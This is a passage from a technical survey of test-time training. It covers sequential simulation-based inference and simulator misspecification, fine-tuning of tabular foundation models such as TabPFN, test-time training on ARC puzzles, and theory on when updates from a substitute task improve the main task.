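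The procedure fits the definition of test-time training, though researchers in this field rarely use the name. Zhang, Li and Tang (2026) do use it in *Adapting Neural Posterior Estimators for Simulation-Based Inference in Agent-Based Models*. They trained a network on a simulated market whose traders switched strategies readily, then adapted it to a market with half the switching intensity. Over 20 repeats, the median distance from a reference posterior was 0.136 when they updated all the weights and 0.294 with LoRA, which needs less compute because it learns only a small correction to each weight matrix. They adapted the network with the same simulator that produced the observation, so the test shows that a network can adjust to a known change of settings, but not whether it can handle a gap between simulator and reality.

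TTT-SCL is the analogous method for causal graphs, but it also refits the equations to the test table, whereas sequential estimation changes only the simulator's parameters.

### Two rounds with a correction

Suppose θ is the moisture of a field relative to the regional average, and the prior is normal with mean 0 and variance 4. The simulator adds probe noise with variance 1, and the real probe reads 3. The exact posterior is easy to calculate here and has mean 2.4 and variance 0.8.

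After a short first round, the network's estimate might have a mean of 2 and a variance of 1. The second round draws its parameters from this estimate, which is called the proposal, p̃(θ). If the network trains on these new pairs in the ordinary way, it learns the posterior that would be correct if the proposal were the prior:

| Distribution | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0 | 4 |
| First-round estimate, used as proposal | 2 | 1 |
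| Second round, uncorrected | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Second round, corrected | 2.4 | 0.8 |

The uncorrected answer is too narrow because it uses the reading of 3 twice, once to choose the proposal and once to update it. Each further round would count the same reading again, until the network assigned all its probability to a moisture of exactly 3.

Papamakarios and Murray correct for this after training:

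corrected posterior ∝ q(θ | x_o) · p(θ) / p̃(θ).

For normal distributions, this correction adds the prior's precision, which is the inverse of its variance, and subtracts the proposal's. The uncorrected precision is 2, the prior's is 0.25 and the proposal's is 1, so the corrected precision is 2 + 0.25 − 1 = 1.25, which is a variance of 0.8. If the network is inaccurate, the result can be negative, which is impossible for a variance. For example, if the network had learned a variance of 1.5 instead of 0.5, the corrected precision would be 0.67 + 0.25 − 1 = −0.08.

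Greenberg, Nonnenmacher and Macke (2019), in *Automatic Posterior Transformation for Likelihood-free Inference*, avoid the subtraction by putting the correction into the loss:

L = −Σ log [ q(θ | x) · (p̃(θ) / p(θ)) / Z(x) ],

where Z(x) makes the expression in brackets a proper probability distribution. Training fits the whole expression to the biased sample, so q on its own approaches the true posterior. The data from all rounds can also go into one training set. For flexible networks, Z(x) is often impossible to calculate, so Greenberg and colleagues replace it with a multiple-choice question: which of these parameter settings produced this x?

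In the multiple-choice version, all the options lie inside the range that the prior allows, so the loss doesn't penalize the network for putting probability outside that range. Deistler, Gonçalves and Macke (2022), in *Truncated proposals for scalable and hassle-free simulation-based inference*, tested this version on recordings from nerve cells in a crab's stomach, using a simulator with 31 parameters. After the second round, only 0.02% of the network's samples were in the permitted range, and after the third practically none were.

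Their alternative draws from the prior in every round but skips parameters to which the current estimate gives almost no probability. In the moisture example, leaving out the least plausible 0.01% of the first-round estimate restricts θ to between about −1.9 and 5.9. Inside that interval the proposal is proportional to the prior, so p̃(θ)/p(θ) is constant and the ordinary loss needs no correction. However, the simulations are less focused. This interval still contains 83% of the prior, so the second round would save few simulations. Truncation helps more when the prior is wide and the data are informative.

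With truncated proposals, Deistler and colleagues completed 13 rounds of 30,000 simulations on the crab recordings. Simulations from the resulting posterior reproduced the summary statistics of the real recordings. This match shows that the method found parameters that fit, but it can't confirm the stated uncertainty because nobody knows the cells' true parameters.

### Real data with four times the variance

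All of these corrections are meant to recover the simulator's own posterior. If the simulator is wrong, even the exact posterior can give a misleading answer.

A probe takes 100 moisture readings in one field. The simulator draws each reading from a normal distribution with variance 1 around the true moisture θ, but the real probe's noise has variance 4. The average of 100 simulated readings differs from θ by about √(1/100) = 0.1, so the simulator's posterior has a standard deviation of 0.1 around the observed average. The real average has a standard error of √(4/100) = 0.2. The simulator's 95% interval of ±0.196 is therefore slightly less than one real standard error on each side, and it contains the true moisture only about 67% of the time.

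Running more simulations near the observation doesn't help. A second round draws θ close to the observed average, but the simulated readings still have a variance of about 1 for every θ, so each round brings the network's standard deviation closer to 0.1, half of what it should be. Collecting more real readings doesn't help either. With 10,000 of them, the stated uncertainty falls to 0.01 and the real error to 0.02, so the interval still misses the true value a third of the time.

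The posterior is at least centred on the right value in this case. As *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation* (2026) notes, exact Bayesian inference with a wrong model settles on the parameters that bring the model closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence, and here that value is the true moisture.

A network may not return even the model's posterior. If its inputs include the variance of the readings as well as their average, it receives a variance of 4, when nearly all its training examples had values between 0.6 and 1.5, so its answer is an extrapolation. *BayesFlow 2* (2026), which describes a software package for amortised inference, contrasts this with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a slower method that calculates with the model's probabilities directly. If that method converges, it returns the model's posterior even when the model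 describes reality badly.

A misspecified simulator can thus cause the network to approximate the simulator's posterior poorly, and that posterior may itself be wrong. *Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators* (2026) similarly finds that methods that concentrate simulations near the observation reduce the error from too few relevant training examples, but cannot make an incompatible simulator produce the observed data.

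For the field, a person could notice the spread of the readings and make the variance a second unknown parameter. Sequential estimation would then work well. In a simulator with dozens of parameters, it is much harder to see which assumption has failed.

### How far networks drift from the simulator's posterior

In *Investigating the Impact of Model Misspecification in Neural Simulation-based Inference*, Cannon, Ward and Schmon (2022) compared three kinds of network: one that learns the posterior, one that learns p(x | θ), and one that learns a ratio from which the posterior follows. They used three simulators for which they could also sample from the exact posterior. They distorted the simulated observations at four levels of severity, with 50 observations for each simulator.

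The first simulator, much like the field example, drew 100 values from a normal distribution with variance 1 and summarised them by their mean and standard deviation. Without distortion, all three networks matched the exact posterior. In one example where added noise had raised the variance to 5, the first two networks gave answers that didn't overlap. Retraining a network from a different random start also changed the size and direction of the error unpredictably, so it couldn't be corrected as a constant bias.

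For a simulated financial market, the distortion was a 16-day burst of volatility. None of the networks was reliable at all levels of distortion. Averaging several networks helped in most settings but didn't prevent every failure. A simple older method, which runs 100,000 simulations and keeps the parameters of the 1% closest to the observation, was more reliable on the other two simulators. It gives a broad range of plausible parameters and has no network that could extrapolate, but it was also overconfident on the financial data.

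Cannon and colleagues left out sequential methods because they expected them to do worse, since a bad first estimate would make the next round simulate in the wrong region of parameter space. This is plausible, but they did not test it. In *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks*, Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues (2024) repeated one of their experiments with a sequential method, which had largely the same problems as the amortised network.

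Their clearest numbers come from a model of reaction times in psychology experiments. It has five parameters, including how quickly a person gathers evidence and how much they need before deciding. Real participants sometimes guess without looking or let their minds wander, and the simulator included neither. Schmitt and colleagues replaced 10% of the reaction times in simulated datasets with such responses, then compared the network's posterior with one from Markov chain Monte Carlo. They used 100 datasets for each condition. The scores below are distances between distributions, where 0 means that they are identical:

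| Replaced responses | Distance from the exact posterior (median) | Distance of the data from the training data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Slow responses | 0.55 | 1.18 |
| Fast guesses | 2.66 | 2.68 |
| Both | 1.90 | 2.33 |

A few fast guesses made the network's error ten times as large. The last column shows a warning signal that can be computed without knowing the true parameters. The network first compresses each dataset into a few summary numbers, and training forces these to follow a standard normal distribution for simulated data. Real data trigger the warning when their summaries fall outside that distribution. In this test, the warning signal was strongest where the posterior was worst.

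The alarm can also miss an error. In a test with normally distributed data, Schmitt and colleagues gave the network only as many summaries as there were parameters to estimate. A wrong variance then didn't trigger the alarm, and the network stayed close to the simulator's posterior. With twice as many summaries, the alarm worked but the network's error grew. In the field example, a network given only the average reading would match the simulator's posterior almost perfectly and trigger no alarm, but its intervals would be half as wide as they should be. Both studies measure accuracy against the faulty simulator's posterior, so their results don't reflect this overconfidence.

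Schmitt and colleagues also checked a COVID-19 simulator against the reported German figures for March and April 2020, and the data passed the test. They read this as evidence that the simulator was adequate for the period. But Germany provides only one time series, and with one series the test detected a missing "carrier" stage of the disease only 63% of the time, compared with 99.8% for missing government interventions. The result is therefore good evidence against an error like the missing interventions, but little evidence against one like the missing carrier stage.

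### Modelling the error

One remedy is to assume that the simulator is wrong somewhere and let a program find out where. Ward, Cannon and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Neural Posterior Estimation and Statistical Model Criticism*, treat each observed summary y as a simulated summary x plus an error. With probability one half, the error is tiny, with a standard deviation of 0.01. Otherwise it comes from a Cauchy distribution, which allows very large values. (Both are in units of the summary's standard deviation across simulations.) The method then works in three steps:

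1. One network learns the posterior q(θ | x) as usual, and another learns which summaries x the simulator tends to produce.
2. Markov chain Monte Carlo draws "denoised" versions of the real summaries, which are plausible for the simulator and differ from y by plausible errors.
3. The first network computes a posterior for each denoised version, and the program pools the results.

For each summary, the second step also gives the probability that the simulator can't match it. In an epidemic simulation, Ward and colleagues moved 5% of weekend cases to the following Monday to mimic late reporting. The method identified the day-to-day correlation in case numbers as the faulty summary, which would help a researcher find the cause. Its posterior was also much narrower than the ordinary network's, so the method isn't robust merely because its estimates are vague.

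Across four tasks with 1,000 observations each, the method usually gave the true parameters a higher probability than the ordinary network did, and was less overconfident. However, Ward and colleagues introduced all the errors themselves and tried only one error model. When they added noise to all ten summaries of one task, the method gave little evidence for or against an error in any of them.

Another limit in the field example is that the data can't show how much extra error the average contains. The simulator can match any average with some value of θ, so the average doesn't stand out as the variance of 4 does. How much the posterior widens therefore depends mostly on the error sizes someone chose beforehand.

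Huang, Bharti and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Robust Statistics for Simulation-based Inference under Model Misspecification*, instead train the network to avoid summaries that differ between simulated and real data. They report robust results on real radio-propagation data for which the simulator was known to be wrong. In the field example, such a network would learn to ignore the variance and would return the simulator's posterior, with its standard deviation of 0.1, rather than extrapolate.

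### A few real cases with known parameters

Researchers can measure the actual errors using real observations with known parameters. If they had probe readings from 50 fields whose moisture was also measured by a better method, they would find errors of about 0.2 instead of 0.1, and could estimate that figure to within roughly 10%.

RoPE, a method by Wehenkel and colleagues, uses a calibration set of this kind. As *Inductive Domain Transfer In Misspecified Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) describes it, a program runs the simulator at the known parameters of each calibration case, so that every real observation gets a simulated partner. It then fine-tunes the network that computes summaries, so that real observations and their partners get similar ones. A small calibration set leaves this translation uncertain, so RoPE adds a second stage. It takes a batch of real test observations and a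 fresh set of simulations, and uses optimal transport, a way of pairing two collections at the lowest total cost, to match them. The matching is soft: each real observation i gets weights w_ij over many simulations j, and its posterior is the weighted average

p(θ | real i) ≈ Σ_j w_ij q(θ | simulation j).

Softer matching widens the posterior, which the field example needs. But if matching is so soft that every real observation matches all simulations equally, the result is the average of the posteriors over all simulations. That average is the prior, so the result contains nothing learned from the data.

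This may explain a weakness that *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification* (2025) reports. In a test with normal distributions, RoPE's stated uncertainties were comparatively good with few calibration cases, but didn't improve significantly with more. The paper attributes this to RoPE's pull towards the prior. Its own method, which learns a correction to the posterior from the calibration set, kept improving and did better than RoPE on that task. The test comes from a paper that proposes a competing method, but a fixed amount of softness would have this effect.

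Some fields can realistically obtain calibration data. *Mind the Gap* (2025) applies optimal transport to a particle-physics example with control data, and concludes that the method corrected the simulator's errors well enough for inference. For the crab's nerve cells, however, no better method exists that could supply the true parameters.

### Unlabelled real data

Without known parameters, a network can still check its answers for consistency. Bayes' rule says that

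p(x) = p(θ) p(x | θ) / p(θ | x),

and the left side doesn't contain θ. A correct posterior must therefore give the same result on the right for every θ. In the earlier example with one reading of 3, the exact posterior gives 0.073 at both θ = 2 and θ = 4. The uncorrected second-round answer gives 0.067 at 2 and 0.110 at 4, which shows that it is wrong even though nobody has told the program the true moisture.

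*Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data* (2025) turns this property into a training loss that applies to any data, including real observations. The paper reports that inference became much more robust on time series and images outside the range of the simulations, even for observations far from all the training data.

The loss fixes the network's poor extrapolation, but it uses the simulator's p(x | θ). On the 100 field readings, the loss would be lowest when the network's output had a standard deviation of exactly 0.1. Many simulators also can't calculate p(x | θ), so a second network has to estimate it, and that network may extrapolate badly too.

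Domain adaptation uses unlabelled data differently. It adds a penalty to training whenever the summaries of real and simulated data have different distributions:

L = L_posterior + λ · distance(summaries of simulated data, summaries of real data).

Aligning the simulated and real summaries can remove the effect of a faulty instrument, but also real differences. Suppose simulated fields have an average moisture of 0, while readings from many real fields average 3. If the probe reads 3 units too high, the alignment corrects the fault. If the region is simply wetter than the prior assumed, the same alignment makes every estimate about 3 units too low. The unlabelled readings are identical in both cases. RoPE's matching has a similar problem, and includes a setting that lets some simulations stay largely unmatched in case the prior is wrong.

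Newer methods try to limit such losses, as the title of *Information-Preserving Domain Transfer with Unlabeled Data in Misspecified Simulation-Based Inference* (2026) suggests. But no method can distinguish a wet region from a faulty probe using these readings alone. Better predictions don't resolve the ambiguity either, because adding 3 to the simulator's output reproduces the real readings as well as adding 3 to every θ does. *Scalable Diffusion SBI for Compositional Inference under Simulator Misspecification* (September 2026) still described a lack of methods that turn more accurate predictions into more accurate posteriors.

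## When the test instance includes labelled examples

In many prediction problems, the test instance includes some of the correct answers. Suppose a farmer has rainfall and soil figures for 200 plots, knows the harvest from 150 of them, and wants predictions for the other 50. The developer can use the 150 known harvests to train the model on the real task, without a substitute task or simulated labels. The developer can also check an update by holding out some of the known harvests and comparing them with the updated model's predictions.

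### Prior-fitted networks

A prior-fitted network trains on a very large number of simulated tables, then makes predictions for a real table in one pass with frozen weights. The best known is TabPFN, which Sypniewski and colleagues used to score causal graphs. The simulator for the latest version, described in Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026), draws a random structural causal model and generates a table from it, as AVICI's simulator does. The label is one of the table's variables rather than the causal graph, and other variables are the features.

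During pretraining, the network sees the labels in some rows and has to predict them in the others. Let D be the labelled rows, x the features of another row and y its label. Training maximises

the average of log q(y | x, D) over simulated tables.

AVICI's objective is the same, with a causal graph in place of y. The ideal network averages the predictions of every process the simulator can produce, weighting each by how well the process explains D. Suppose the simulator contains only two rules for how harvests respond to rain and uses them equally often. For a very wet plot, the first rule predicts 6 tonnes and the second predicts 3. If the 150 labelled plots are nine times as likely under the second rule, the ideal prediction is 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.3 tonnes.

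This approach works well when the simulator is broad. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2025) found in *TabPFN* that the network sometimes beats LASSO, a standard method for linear models with few relevant variables, even on data that satisfy LASSO's assumptions.

But a network can also fail to use the labels it is given. Thomas, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval & Fine-Tuning for In-Context Tabular Models*, gave the first version of TabPFN 1,000 labelled points arranged in three pairs of concentric circles, with two classes. The pattern is obvious to a person, but the network, which has 25 million weights, couldn't separate the classes. It succeeded when they gave it only the 100 labelled points nearest to each point it had to classify.

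### Training on held-out rows

Test-time training uses the labelled rows to change the weights as well. A typical procedure is:

1. Split the labelled rows at random into a context C and a set of questions Q.
2. Let the network predict the labels in Q from the features in Q and the complete rows in C.
3. Take a gradient step that reduces the error on Q.
4. Repeat with new splits, and stop when predictions on a separate validation set no longer improve.
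5. Give the network the labelled rows as context and let it predict the unlabelled ones.

The third step changes the weights θ to

θ − η ∇ Σ −log q(y | x, C; θ), summed over the rows (x, y) in Q,

where η is the step size. The training exercise has the same form as the final question, so the network practises exactly what it will have to do. Researchers in this field usually call the procedure fine-tuning. It is also test-time training when the labelled rows belong to the table in question and the new weights serve only that table.

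### One gradient step in a linear model

It isn't obvious that training on the labelled rows should beat simply showing them to the network. Gozeten, Ildiz and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Training Provably Improves Transformers as In-context Learners*, analysed a case simple enough to solve exactly. Each row has d independent, normally distributed features, and its label is a weighted sum of them, y = xᵀβ, without noise. The model is a transformer reduced to one linear layer. From n context rows with features X and labels y, it predicts the label of a new row x as

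xᵀ W Xᵀy.

The model estimates β by multiplying Xᵀy, a rough estimate of nβ, by the matrix W, which holds its only weights. If β is equally likely to point in any direction during pretraining, the best W is the identity matrix divided by n + d + 1. The model's squared error is then (d + 1)/(n + d + 1), scaled so that always predicting zero gives an error of 1.

Now the model takes one gradient step on k further labelled rows, with the best possible step size. The error falls by approximately

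k/(k + d) × d³/(n + d)³.

Gozeten and colleagues also calculated what happens when W starts at zero, which discards the pretraining. The table shows the results for large datasets with half as many context rows as features. Its last column gives the result of applying their formula for the frozen model to all n + k rows, assuming the model was pretrained for that context length.

| Training rows per feature (k/d) | Pretrained, one step | From zero, one step | Frozen, all rows in context |
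|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

Pretraining helps when labelled rows are scarce, but it hurts beyond 0.9 training rows per feature. A single gradient step can add only a rank-one matrix to W, which isn't enough to correct the pretrained matrix, whereas a model that starts from zero can store the new β almost directly.

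The last column is always the lowest. When the pretraining tasks match the test task, the model is more accurate if it is shown all the labelled rows than if it is trained on some of them. The gradient step then saves computing time, because later predictions need a shorter context, but it doesn't improve accuracy.

A mismatch changes this. Let A be the part of the error that comes from a poor fit between the pretrained W and the new β, and B the part that comes from the limited context. The frozen model's error is about A + B, and one step reduces it by about

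k/(k + d) × A²/(A + B).

For a given B, the benefit therefore grows with the mismatch. (One sentence in the paper states the opposite, but it contradicts the formula.)

Gozeten and colleagues' most extreme example has 500 features. In pretraining, the first feature never affects the label, while in the test task it is the only one that does. Their formulas give these errors for 250 context rows and 1,000 training rows:

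| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Frozen, 250 rows in context | 1.22 |
| Frozen, all 1,250 rows in context | 1.20 |
| Pretrained, one step | 0.68 |
| From zero, one step | 0.35 |

The frozen model does worse than always predicting zero, and a thousand extra rows of context barely help, because the model doesn't use the one feature that matters. This is a linear analogue of training on a simulator that leaves out part of reality. Labelled examples can correct the omission only if they are used to update the weights.

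A full transformer has many layers and usually takes many steps, so the exact thresholds won't carry over. But the pattern did appear when Gozeten and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early language model architecture, on linear tasks and reversed which features mattered most between pretraining and testing. Pretraining helped when there were few training rows, but a randomly initialised network did better with many.

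### Shorter contexts for TabPFN

Gozeten and colleagues then applied test-time training to TabPFN v2, the 2025 version, on a collection of real tables. They trained it on 1,000 labelled rows from each table, in groups of n rows, with 50 iterations per group. With 200 rows in its context, the trained network was almost as accurate as the frozen network with 1,000 rows.

They describe this as a fivefold reduction in the samples required, but the trained network still needed 1,000 labelled rows. It used most of them in training instead of in its context, so a farmer with only 200 labelled plots would not get the same result. The practical gain is speed, because the number of comparisons in a transformer's attention grows with the square of the context length. A context one fifth as long needs about one twenty-fifth as many comparisons, which saves time overall if the same table has to answer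 many questions.

### Gains on medium-sized tables

Rubachev, Kotelnikov and colleagues (2025), in *On Finetuning Tabular Foundation Models*, tested whether training also makes TabPFN v2 more accurate when the frozen version already has every training row in its context. Their tables averaged about 15,000 rows. Each gradient step used 1,024 rows as questions and the rest as context. They measured the average improvement over a carefully tuned conventional neural network:

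| Method | Average improvement |
|---|---|
| TabPFN v2, frozen | 1.15% |
| XGBoost (boosted decision trees) | 2.35% |
| TabM, a conventional deep network | 2.54% |
| TabPFN v2, fine-tuned | 3.17% |
| Five fine-tuned copies of TabPFN v2, averaged | 3.90% |

TabPFN did worse than the other methods before fine-tuning and better than them afterwards. The gain varied a lot between datasets. Prediction error fell from 4.83 to 2.80 on a dataset called pol, but only from 0.398 to 0.382 on California house prices. Updating all the weights worked about as well as updating a small subset, and usually took less time.

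To see what had changed, Rubachev and colleagues looked at the attention weights in the last layer, which determine how much each labelled row influences a prediction. They used these weights to average the known labels. On the pol dataset, the error of this average fell from 6.85 before fine-tuning to 3.17 after. The network had evidently learned which rows of this table count as similar. It can't learn this in advance from simulated data, because what counts as similar differs from table to table.

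In eight other datasets, the test rows come from a later period than the training rows. Fine-tuning usually still helped, but TabPFN's results were less stable than TabM's, and on Sberbank's Moscow housing data, fine-tuning often made them worse. Training on past labels can fit the model more closely to conditions that no longer hold.

Thomas and colleagues combined training with their nearest-row contexts, using the first version of TabPFN. They tested it on 95 datasets and averaged the middle half of the AUROC scores:

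| Datasets | Frozen | Frozen, nearest rows | Fine-tuned, nearest rows | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 with under 2,000 rows | 89.8 | 92.2 | 93.7 | 90.7 |
| 48 with at least 2,000 rows | 92.7 | 95.5 | 96.8 | 96.5 |

More than half of the improvement came from choosing the nearest rows as context, without changing the weights. Fine-tuning added another 1.5 points on the smaller datasets and 1.3 on the larger ones. The nearest rows brought no further gain when Thomas and colleagues fine-tuned the network on random contexts and introduced those rows only afterwards, so the two steps had to be done together.

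Fine-tuning takes a moderate amount of time. *Fine-tuned In-Context Learning Transformers are Excellent Tabular Data Classifiers* (2024) reports that fine-tuning a similar network took 68 seconds on average and at most 220. It took longer on Rubachev and colleagues' larger tables. On a census dataset with 26,000 training rows, fine-tuning took 25 minutes, compared with 18 seconds for the frozen network.

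### Overfitting on small tables

A network with millions of weights can memorise a few hundred labelled rows without learning anything that applies to the unlabelled ones. When Rubachev and colleagues cut four datasets to a fraction of their size, the gains from fine-tuning were often too small to distinguish from chance.

Tanna, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Fine-Tuning for Tabular Foundation Models*, found actual harm. They compared two ways of training. One splits the labelled rows into context and questions, as in the procedure above, and the other is standard supervised fine-tuning. These are the average accuracies for four of their six models on TALENT, a benchmark of 155 datasets in their version:

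| Model | Frozen | Context and questions | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 85.1% | 85.2% | 84.6% |
| TabICL | 84.7% | 83.4% | 76.7% |
| OrionMSP | 84.6% | 84.0% | 79.1% |
| TabDPT | 84.1% | 82.6% | 82.0% |

Most models did best with frozen weights, and fine-tuning did less damage when its format preserved the network's use of context. Supervised fine-tuning lowered TabPFN's accuracy from 83.3% to 82.2% on tables with fewer than 1,000 rows, but raised it from 85.6% to 85.8% on tables with 1,000 to 10,000 rows.

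Differences in training settings may explain why these results seem to conflict with the gains that Rubachev and colleagues found. Rubachev and colleagues tried ten learning rates for each dataset and checked the validation score every ten steps. Tanna and colleagues used a narrower range of learning rates and trained for up to ten passes through the data. Technical problems may also have affected some of their results. For example, a sixth model, Mitra, was only 39% accurate when frozen, less than half as accurate as a random forest. The study is good evidence that careless fine-tuning does harm, but weaker evidence that fine-tuning can't help when done carefully.

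Careful fine-tuning is hardest on small tables, because they leave few labelled rows for deciding when to stop. If a developer sets aside 20 of 100 labelled rows for validation, each one accounts for five percentage points of the measured accuracy. Bühler, Purucker and Hutter (2026), in *Causal Data Augmentation for Robust Fine-Tuning of Tabular Foundation Models*, address this problem with a method much like TTT-SCL. They fit a structural causal model to the table, simulate extra labelled rows from it, and fine-tune on the real and simulated rows together.

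Fine-tuning on extra rows generated from a fitted causal model raised the median normalised AUROC on 33 datasets to 0.12, from 0.10 with ordinary fine-tuning. The gain in accuracy is small, but validation also became a better guide to test performance, as the gap between the two, measured by correlation, fell from 0.67 to 0.30. Three generators without a causal model scored between −0.01 and −0.09, worse than ordinary fine-tuning. The extra rows can discourage memorisation if the fitted causal model is roughly right, but they can't add information that the original table lacks.

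### Frozen tabular models in 2026

As in stereo vision, static models now match many of these gains. The first TabPFN handled about 1,000 rows of clean numerical data, while TabPFN-3 handles up to a million rows. It still trains only on simulated tables, but its simulator covers patterns in space and time, and tasks where the test rows differ from the labelled ones. On TabArena, a benchmark of 51 real datasets, the frozen network beat tuned ensembles of boosted trees in at least 80% of comparisons. It also beat a tuned ensemble of the previous TabPFN, even though that version had further training on real tables.

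*TabICLv2* (2026) reports that training on real tables improved the previous version's average rank on TALENT from 5.45 to 5.11. TabICLv2 itself did better than both, with an average rank of 4.66. The training on real tables produced one set of weights for all later tables, so it was ordinary fine-tuning.

Prior Labs also sells a "thinking" mode, which uses more computation on each table and does considerably better than the standard network. It uses no real data from elsewhere and no other model. The extra computation may not involve changing weights, so the result can't count as evidence for test-time training. The fine-tuning studies above mostly used older networks, and a gain over TabPFN v2 may shrink or disappear with TabPFN-3.

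### Puzzles with a few examples

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) poses the same kind of problem with far fewer labels. Each puzzle shows two to seven pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. People design the puzzles so that each needs a different rule.

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) first trained language models on puzzles generated by programs. Some programs produced new examples of ARC's 400 public training puzzles. GPT-4 models wrote another 6,426 programs for puzzles with new rules. These programs act as the simulator, although the language models had already learned from ordinary text.

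For a test puzzle with K example pairs, the method makes K small practice puzzles. Each one hides the answer to a different pair and shows the others:

practice puzzle j = (all pairs except j, input j) → output j.

Four example pairs thus give four practice puzzles. A program turns these into up to 250 by rotating and mirroring the grids, swapping colours and changing the order of the pairs. The model trains on them for two passes, updating only a small set of added weights used only for this puzzle. It then answers several transformed versions of the real question. A program reverses the transformations and submits the two most common answers, and the puzzle counts as solved if either is exactly right.

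Test-time training raised the number of puzzles solved by a model with one billion weights from about 5 to 29 out of 80. The model solved 13 without the rotations and other transformations, and 18 when it trained on single pairs without the others as context. The second result again suggests that training tasks should have the same form as the test.

The table shows results on the full public evaluation set of 400 puzzles. BARC, the system from *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (2024), also trains on a large set of generated puzzles.

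| System | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Akyürek and colleagues' model, no test-time training | 18.3% |
| The same model, test-time training | 47.1% |
| BARC's network, its own test-time training | 39.3% |
| BARC's network, Akyürek and colleagues' test-time training | 53.0% |
| The previous system plus BARC's program-writing model | 61.9% |
| Average person | 60.2% |

Some of the rise from 18.3% to 47.1% may come from voting, which the method also adds, rather than from changing the weights. *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025) measures the two effects separately on the contest's private puzzles. Voting over transformed versions multiplied accuracy by 2.6, and test-time training multiplied it by a further factor of about 3. The public scores probably overstate accuracy somewhat, because the combined system fell from 61.9% to 47.5% on puzzles that the organisers had kept hidden.

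Broadening the simulator with puzzles invented by GPT-4 gave worse results after test-time training than leaving them out. Akyürek and colleagues show examples of invented puzzles in which they could find no simple rule, so part of the added variety was noise.

*ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the organisers' report, calls test-time training a dominant approach among that year's entries based on language models. Test-time training is no longer the leading approach on the original puzzles. By early 2025, OpenAI's general-purpose model o3 had solved 82.8% of the public evaluation set, and much stronger general models have appeared since. The organisers have also released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2. Researchers still train small, specialised networks for each puzzle, and *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (2026) examines how two of these networks, VARC and TRM, depend on the amount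 of training before and after they receive the puzzle.

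## What decides whether the update helps

Developers can use held-out labels to check whether an update improved the predictions, but they can't do this with only an unlabelled photograph or table of measurements. They then have to rely on theory and earlier experiments to judge which updates tend to work.

### When the two tasks agree

An update on a substitute task moves the weights in whatever direction reduces the substitute loss. Let g_s be the gradient of that loss and g_m the gradient of the main loss, both with respect to the shared weights. Sun and colleagues proved that one step on the substitute task also lowers the main loss if, for some positive ε,

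⟨g_m, g_s⟩ > ε,

where ⟨ , ⟩ is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching entries. Their theorem assumes that the main loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, and β-smooth, which limits how fast its gradient can change. It also assumes that neither gradient is longer than G, and it uses the step size η = ε/(βG²).

The proof rests on a consequence of smoothness:

l_m(θ − η g_s) ≤ l_m(θ) − η⟨g_m, g_s⟩ + (η²β/2)‖g_s‖².

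The middle term is the gain from moving in a helpful direction, and the last term is the most that curvature can cancel. At the chosen step size, the gain is more than ε²/(βG²) and curvature cancels at most half that amount, so the main loss falls. This short version of the argument doesn't assume convexity, which matters because the losses of deep networks aren't convex.

A small linear example shows how the update can help or hurt. Suppose both losses are squared errors, the input has length 1, and the encoder outputs two features, both equal to 1. The main head adds them and predicts 2, but the right answer is 3. The substitute head reads only the first feature and predicts 1. If the right answer to the substitute task is 2, a step of size η raises the first feature to 1 + η and the main prediction to 2 + η. A step of size 1 makes the main prediction correct, while a step larger than 2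 makes it worse. If the right answer to the substitute task is 0, the step lowers the first feature, and a step of any size makes the main prediction worse.

Sun and colleagues measured the inner product in their image classifier on 75 test sets, covering 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. The average inner product over a test set had a correlation of 0.93 with the improvement from standard test-time training and 0.89 with that from the online version. This is good evidence that the theorem's condition matters in deep networks too. But each data point is an average over a whole test set, so the result doesn't show that the inner product predicts success on a single image. An operator also couldn't calculate the inner product during deployment, because g_m depends on the unknown label.

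A substitute task can work very well for joint training but badly for test-time updates. *MT3* (2021) used a task based on BYOL, a method that trains a network to give similar features to differently altered copies of an image. Joint training with this task raised average accuracy 7.3 percentage points above joint training with rotation. But updating on a single test image then lowered accuracy by 0.5 points on average, whereas ten steps of rotation training had raised it by 2.3. Ten steps with the BYOL task lowered accuracy further.

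### Overfitting to the substitute task

The theorem covers a single step, and later steps may do damage even if the first one helps. Liu, Kothari and colleagues (2021), in *TTT++*, calculated what happens if training continues until the features carry no information about the class beyond what the substitute label reveals. They assumed that the model had solved both tasks perfectly in training and that the features for each substitute label keep their training distribution. The accuracy is then

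Σ_s P(s) Σ_c P(c | s)²,

where s is the substitute label and c the class. The square appears because the main head in effect guesses a class with probabilities P(c | s), and the true class is an independent draw with the same probabilities.

With two classes, a substitute label that points to the right class 90% of the time gives an accuracy of 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and one that is right 70% of the time gives 0.58. Rotation is the extreme case because a program rotates images of every class by the same four angles, so the angle is unrelated to the class. With ten equally common classes, the formula then gives 10%, the same as random guessing. Rotation training can therefore help only if it stops long before accuracy falls this far, as it does in Sun's method, which takes ten small steps.

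Liu and colleagues demonstrated the failure on points arranged in two interlocking crescents. The main task was to tell which crescent a point belonged to, and the substitute task was to tell which side of a straight line it was on. A small network got over 99% of points right on both tasks before the researchers shifted and rotated the data. After mild changes, training on the substitute task worked well. After one severe change, which had reduced accuracy to 50%, this training moved the network's boundary between the crescents even further from the right place.

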